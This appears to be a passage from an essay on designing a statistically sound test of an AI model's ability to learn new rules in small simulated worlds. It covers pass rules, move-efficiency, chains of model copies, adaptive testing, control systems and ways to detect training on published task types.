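Nobody would know the true correlation before the test, so the simplest approach is to average the four results in each family and treat the 30 averages as the sample. Thirty clusters is still rather few. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50, below which the usual formulas tend to understate the error. A standard small-sample correction widens the margin slightly, to ±14.5 points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) considers a Bayesian method that models the clusters directly.

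### Writing the pass rule first

The tester publishes the pass rule on day 1, before anyone has results to fit it to. It has three requirements.

To pass on breadth, a model must solve enough tasks that the lower end of the 95% interval for its success rate is above 50%. With 30 families of four tasks, that takes a score of about 65%. A score of 60% would be inconclusive, because the interval would run from about 46% to 74%. A model that would solve 65% of all such tasks has only about an even chance of passing, and a model needs a true rate of about 71% to pass four times in five. The 50% threshold is arbitrary, so the tester should also publish the full range of people's scores on the same tasks.

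For learning, the tester counts moves. ARC Prize estimates how many moves a level takes for a player who already understands the game. Any moves beyond that number are the cost of working out the rules. Suppose that an informed player needs 20 moves for each task in a family, and that the following players solve all four tasks:

| Player | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
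| Median person | 60 | 35 | 25 | 22 |
| Model A | 70 | 40 | 26 | 22 |
| Model B | 24 | 23 | 24 | 23 |
| Model C | 60 | 58 | 61 | 59 |

Model A learns the rule about as quickly as a person does. Model C starts again each time, although its success rate is perfect. Model B either guessed the rule or already knew it, so this family gives no evidence about its learning. A model passes if its number of extra moves, averaged over the families, falls across the four tasks and ends up no higher than the median person's. The tester separately reports families where a model guessed or already knew the rule. If there are many of them, the rules weren't new enough.

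For inheritance, the last copy in a chain must beat a lone copy that has had the same number of turns in the same world. The average of the ten differences must be larger than its margin of error, which is about ±14 points if the differences have a standard deviation of 20 points.

This requirement is hard to meet. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) describes an ideal case in which each learner updates its beliefs perfectly and passes all of them on. Such a chain does exactly as well as one learner with all the evidence, so a chain can beat a lone copy only if that copy makes poor use of its experience, as Cook and colleagues' long-lived agent apparently did. All six models in Liu's experiment would have failed this test. A tie would still show that the copies can pass on what they know, and the tester should report it as that, not as accumulation.

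### A test that can stop at any moment

Giving every model the same 30 families wastes money on tasks that are much too easy or too hard for it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, proposed an "anytime" test, which the tester can stop at any moment and which becomes more accurate the longer it runs. It was meant to work for animals, people and machines of any speed, so it starts with the simplest possible world and a time limit of about a microsecond. It then repeats these steps:

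1. Choose a world of the current complexity that the player has not met before.
2. Let the player act until the time runs out, and average its rewards, which range from −1 to 1. Random play earns an average of zero.
3. Multiply the complexity by (1 + reward/2).
4. Increase the time limit by half.

The score is the average reward across all the worlds so far. A player at complexity 8 that earns 0.5 moves up to 10, and one that earns −0.5 moves down to 6. The change in complexity depends on the size of the reward because a player could otherwise fail a hard world by a tiny amount, return to the easy worlds and collect high rewards there. A tiny failure lowers the complexity only slightly, and a big failure damages the score.

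The time limit grows quickly. It reaches one second after about 35 worlds, and from then on each world takes about a third of the total time so far. A week would be enough for only about 65 worlds, and the last would take more than two days. A language model that needs several seconds per move would score zero on more than half of those worlds. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also describe a version that counts moves instead of time, which would suit this protocol better.

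Adaptive difficulty could save a lot of money. As *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) explains, a task is most informative when the player has a 50% chance of solving it. In the simplest statistical model, the information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so a task with a 50% chance is worth about five with a 95% chance. Suppose a player has a 50% chance on 10 of the 30 families, and a chance of either 95% or 5% on the other 20. Those 10 families would provide about 72% of the information for a third of the price.

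But the tester has to know which ten they are. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) cites a method that needs up to 90% fewer items, but notes that such methods typically require items whose difficulty is already known, which may not be the case for a new test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe calculate difficulty from the program that defines each world. The tester could instead estimate difficulty from the human results from days 2 and 3, although tasks that are hard for people aren't always hard for models.

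A tester could adapt the procedure in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025). It starts at medium difficulty, chooses each item at random from the five most informative, and stops when the standard error is small enough. If the tester instead stopped whenever the model was above the pass mark, almost any borderline model would pass, because it would be above the mark at some point.

An adaptive test also changes what the score means. A strong model and a weak one may both solve about half of the tasks chosen for them, so the raw pass rate may not match the rate on the full test, as *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) warns. The requirement for breadth would have to specify a level of difficulty instead of a percentage. Choosing one family at a time would be slow, because the tester would have to wait for each result before choosing the next family. Three eight-hour batches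 of five families each would halve the cost and still fit into a day.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) report in *On the universality of cognitive tests* that people did not clearly beat simple learning programs on an early version of the anytime test. They suggest several possible reasons, including that the prototype wasn't adaptive and its patterns were too simple, and conclude that it didn't measure intelligence properly. They could reach that conclusion only because they had also tested systems that were supposed to do badly.

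### Systems that should fail

The protocol needs control systems for the same reason. One is a small open model that the tester fine-tunes on thousands of tasks from a single family. It should do very well on new tasks from that family and badly on the other 29. If it passes the whole test, the families are too similar.

Another is a program that searches without understanding the rules. The winner of ARC-AGI-3's preview competition scored 12.58% with a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen. The runner-up, with 6.71%, built a map of the game states it had reached. Both systems explored as much as they could to find a winning combination. If such a program came close to the pass mark, the tester would have to allow fewer moves or discard the families it could solve.

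The chains need their own control, so in some of them each copy receives notes from a different world. These copies should barely improve, because their notes contain the wrong rules. If they improve as much as copies in the real chains, the benefit probably comes from general advice, such as trying every button once, rather than from accumulated knowledge of the world.

If any control system passes, the model's own pass doesn't count.

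### Three possible results

Suppose a model solves 78% of the tasks in both harnesses, with an interval from 66% to 90%. Its extra moves fall as quickly as people's, its chains beat the lone copies by 20 points, and every control system fails. This is a clear pass, and it supports the claim that this version of the model can work out unfamiliar rules of the kinds the generator produces, about as efficiently as people new to them, and that fresh copies can build on what earlier ones found. In Chollet's terms, this is good evidence of broad generalisation within small simulated worlds. It isn't evidence that the model could run a shop or choose a good research question, since nothing in the test resembled those tasks.

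The model would clearly fail if, for example, it solved 20% of the tasks, with an interval from 8% to 32%, while people solved 70%. The claim that it learns new rules as people do would then be false for these tasks and harnesses. Without the human results, the score might be low only because the tasks were unreasonable. The model could still be very useful for familiar work, and its failure wouldn't show that its successor will fail.

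The result is hardest to interpret when a model scores 35% in the standard harness and 80% in one its developer supplied. Chollet distinguishes general settings from harnesses built for a benchmark. By that distinction, the model passes if the developer's harness only preserves its reasoning, but if the harness contains a search program written for games of this kind, only the combined system passes. In doubtful cases, the tester can put a much weaker model in the same harness. If the weaker model also passes, the harness probably accounts for most of the score.

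### Objections and repairs

The same people designed all 30 families, so the families may have more in common with each other than with the rest of the world. If those designers like puzzles about switches and doors, a model that is good at switches and doors will do well in every family. The margin of error doesn't account for this, because it covers only other families from the same generator. The best fix is to hire several teams with different backgrounds, such as chemists, linguists and board-game designers, and report the results for each team. If six teams write five families each, and family scores from the same team correlate at 0.2, the margin grows from ±14 to about ±19 points, but the wider margin better reflects the uncertainty. Some teams should also work without language models, because of ARIA's concern about worlds that models help to make.

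Once the tester publishes the method, developers can build similar generators and train models on their output. *Witness* (2026) suggests that this would work to some extent. The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter model on generated puzzle games, and its score on a private test rose from 2.1 to 5.4. It also gained an average of 4.1 points on four other benchmarks of discovery, so at least part of what it learned was useful elsewhere.

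To detect this kind of training, a tester can leave some types of rule unpublished. *Witness* separates new combinations of practised rules from rules that were absent from training, and the same division would work here. A model that does much better on the published types has probably practised them. But with 20 published families and 10 secret ones, the margin of error on the difference is about ±29 points, so one run would reveal only a very large effect. Testing an older model, frozen before publication, on the same families would show whether the secret ones are harder. The tester will need new types of rule after a few rounds.

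A model may also fail because the tester used it badly. In *Witness*, the best of 18 leading models solved only 24% of the private levels, and scores depended on how the software presented the game and how the researchers set up the agent. The developer should therefore be free to submit its best general harness on day 1, before the families exist, and every player should get an ungraded practice family to learn the controls. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo sensibly suggest that the interface can differ between players as long as it neither adds nor hides information about the task. This would allow a text version for models and a picture for people, but not a list of likely rules. Even with these precautions, a failure is weaker evidence than a pass, because someone may later find a better set-up.

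No repair fully deals with abilities that take months to show, such as noticing that a project has been going in the wrong direction since spring. A tester could give a few models a version of the larger worlds that lasts several weeks, and check whether the one-week results predict which models do well. Like any check of predictive validity, that would take many models. Until someone does it, testers who report a pass should also state the length of the longest task in the test, which in this design is two days of machine time, or less than three hours of a person's time.
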